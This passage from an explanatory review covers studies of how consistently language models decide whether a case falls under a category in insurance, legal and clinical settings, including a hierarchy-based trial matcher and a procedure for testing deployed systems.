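|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Options: A, covered; B, not covered | A | 39% |
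| Options: A, not covered; B, covered | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 44% |

A model gave the same decision under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Tossing a coin for each decision would produce about eight such combinations on average.

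Many of the weaker models seem to have given the same answer to every question. If a model always answered "yes" or "A", its answers would imply that the policyholder was covered under five wordings and not covered under the other four. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct split five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios. Unlike Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests of examples and properties, this design reveals a tendency to answer "yes".

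GPT-4 did much better than the other models. At least seven of its nine decisions matched in 125 scenarios, but all nine matched in only five scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wordings are hard for people too, and few judges or claims handlers would ask a model whether it disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four wordings that most often gave the minority decision, the remaining five all gave the same decision in only 33% of combinations.

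Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people who had answered the same scenarios in an earlier study (about 30 per scenario). GPT-4 came closest to the people's answers. With the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into decisions, it matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would match 61%. In one scenario, a policy covered water damage from a sudden flow "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe". An artist had filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

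This comparison does not show that people are more consistent than GPT-4, because the people did not answer nine versions of each question. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2025 study by Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from past American cases. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

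Two other studies found that smaller changes in wording can reverse an answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for variations on Newsom's questions that would reverse the answer, and found that very subtle ones were enough. Their experiment shows that a lawyer could search for a prompt that gives a favourable answer, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would get a different answer by accident. Jonathan Choi's 2025 study, which Purushothama and colleagues summarise, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions, and found that the answers of several models were considerably sensitive to wording. Some of the paraphrases changed the question too much for a fair test.

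Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked models from 2024 which side should win in 500 difficult legal disputes, repeating each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 named each side at least once in 10.6% of the disputes, and Gemini 1.5 did so in 50.4%. A dispute counted even if only one of the 20 answers differed, so these rates exaggerate how evenly the models were split. The questions also concerned whole cases rather than the meaning of one term.

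### Newer models and the standard of comparison

Most of the models in the insurance experiment had little training beyond prediction and instruction-following. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's argument that a vast amount of text is enough. The results are good evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about the assistants people use now.

Newer models appear to be more consistent. In a 2026 follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 (2025) with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but its decisions still did not closely match people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. As in the clinical study, greater consistency did not guarantee better answers.

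Models can also be more uniform than human decision-makers. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared how a GPT model and human judges decided which state's law should apply to an accident. The model followed the law at least as often as the judges in every condition, and changing which party was more sympathetic swayed neither the model nor the judges. Because the law supplied an expected answer, the experiment is better evidence about how models apply a clear rule than about how they decide whether a concept covers a case, such as whether a trampoline counts as landscaping.

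When a word's meaning is disputed, there may be no single right answer for a model to give consistently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that the word has one. If people are evenly divided over a case, a model that confidently gives the same decision every time hides the disagreement. Someone who wants evidence of ordinary meaning should therefore want the model's answers to show how people are divided. An insurer deciding claims instead needs the same decision whenever the facts are the same, and can get it by writing a definition that settles the doubtful cases.

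In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers to interpret legal texts. They distinguish whether a model gives stable answers from whether its answers measure what people understand by a word. Better training has made answers more stable, but surveying people is still the more direct way to learn what they think.

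### A clinical-trial matcher that looks up the hierarchy

An organisation can avoid some contradictions by taking the concept hierarchy from another source instead of asking the model. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds clinical trials a patient could join. The system uses GPT-4.1 (2025) mainly to translate text, with GPT-5 for some repairs, and takes the is-a links from SNOMED CT.

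1. The language model rewrites each trial's entry requirements as formal conditions and links the medical terms to SNOMED CT concepts.
2. It does the same with the patient's record.
3. A program adds what follows from the hierarchy. For example, a patient with acute appendicitis has appendicitis.
4. A database query finds the trials whose conditions the patient meets.
5. A language model checks the original text of each match.

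If step 1 or 2 identified the right concepts, the system will always count acute appendicitis as a kind of appendicitis in step 3, however the trial or the record was worded.

Real records are often vague, so the system also has to guess whether a patient could have a more specific condition than the one recorded. It uses a language model to judge whether a doctor would surely have recorded the missing detail. If a record mentions only "appendicitis", a trial for acute appendicitis remains a possible match, but a trial for ruptured suppurative appendicitis does not, because a doctor would have noted something so serious. The system stores these judgments so that an expert can inspect them.

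Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 59 synthetic patients and 3,621 real trials. When the goal was to treat the patient's main complaint, it found an average of 3.25 suitable trials per patient, against 2.17 for TrialGPT, an earlier system that searches for similar text. It found 92% to 94% of the suitable trials that any of the tested methods had found. This figure leaves out trials that every method missed, and GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable. (Two clinicians who checked 27 of its judgments accepted 25 and 24 of them.)

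On a second set of 50 synthetic patients with official labels, the system found only 45% to 54% of the suitable trials, but TrialGPT found even fewer, 14% to 27%.

The proof that the system finds every match covers only the formal conditions, not the original text. Zhou and colleagues examined cases that TrialGPT had found and their system had missed. Of the 57 clear failures, 27 came from mistakes in translating the patient's record or the trial's requirements. The hierarchy cannot correct a record that the model has linked to the wrong concept, but an expert can find and fix the faulty link. That is harder to do when a model computes the answer afresh each time.

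An insurer could divide the work the same way. The model would identify "my kid's trike" in a claim as a child's tricycle, and a program would look up whether the policy counts a child's tricycle as a vehicle. This differs from the solver-based repairs described earlier, which start from the model's own beliefs and can settle on a false one. But the study did not measure consistency directly or compare the system with one in which a model judged the is-a links, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy.

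### No published results from systems in use

No published study appears to have measured how often a deployed medical, insurance or legal system contradicts itself about a category, or how those contradictions affected people. The rules for medical staff were invented, the insurance disputes were hypothetical, and the patients in the trial-matching study were synthetic. The clinical analysis used mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, but it measured whether models repeated them in test cases and did not measure harm to patients.

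Waldon and colleagues list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have used chatbots to interpret law. *Snell* is the best-documented American example, but the chatbots' answers did not affect the outcome, so the case can't show whether chatbots help courts reach better decisions.

A useful study would find pairs of an insurer's past claims that differ only in wording or in details irrelevant to coverage, and compare the decisions. It would also need to record when staff overruled the system, because a contradiction that a claims handler catches takes some time to correct, but a customer may lose their home if nobody catches it. It should also examine decisions by staff working without the system, since people may also treat similar claims differently.

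### How an organisation could test its own system

Without results from deployed systems, an organisation has to test its own. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues argue that exhaustive testing is necessary in any high-stakes application, and that the computing cost is manageable because it covers only the domain in use. The evidence supports a procedure like this:

1. **List the concepts that decisions depend on.** For a vehicle policy, these include "vehicle", "accessory" and every exclusion. A wrong answer about jamgrass probably won't hurt anyone, so most of a model's general knowledge doesn't need testing.
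2. **Write down the authoritative answers.** Someone who knows the contract or the clinical guideline should decide which things fall under each concept, including doubtful cases such as electric scooters and mobility aids. Wikidata can suggest items to consider, but it can't say what the policy covers.
3. **Ask about each link in several natural wordings.** Some questions should have yes as the correct answer and others no, to expose a model that favours one of them. Repeating a few questions word for word shows how much the answers vary by chance.
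4. **Test the decision as well as the link.** A model may know that an orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon and still fail to apply a rule about surgeons. The test should put the same rule to every kind of member, along with some non-members.
5. **Score consistency and correctness separately.** Mixed answers point to unclear wording, an unclear definition or an unstable model. Uniformly wrong answers suggest that the model is using a different category from the organisation's. It also helps to count false acceptances and false refusals separately, because they harm different people.
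6. **Fix the cause, then run the test again.** If the definition is unclear, rewrite it. If the model keeps using the everyday category, put the definition in the prompt or have a program look up the answer.
7. **Retest after every change** to the model, the prompt, the settings or the policy itself.

In the insurance experiment, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) answered the plain yes-or-no question by saying that the policyholder was covered in 80 of the 138 scenarios. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions gave that answer in none of them. An organisation that tested one version and then switched to the other would have learned almost nothing about the system it was using.

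A test also needs enough cases to detect rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, or about 1,000 wrong decisions a year for an insurer with 100,000 annual claims. Four wordings of one question are not four independent cases. The organisation should therefore add new items and wordings over time, including some from real claims where staff and the system disagreed.
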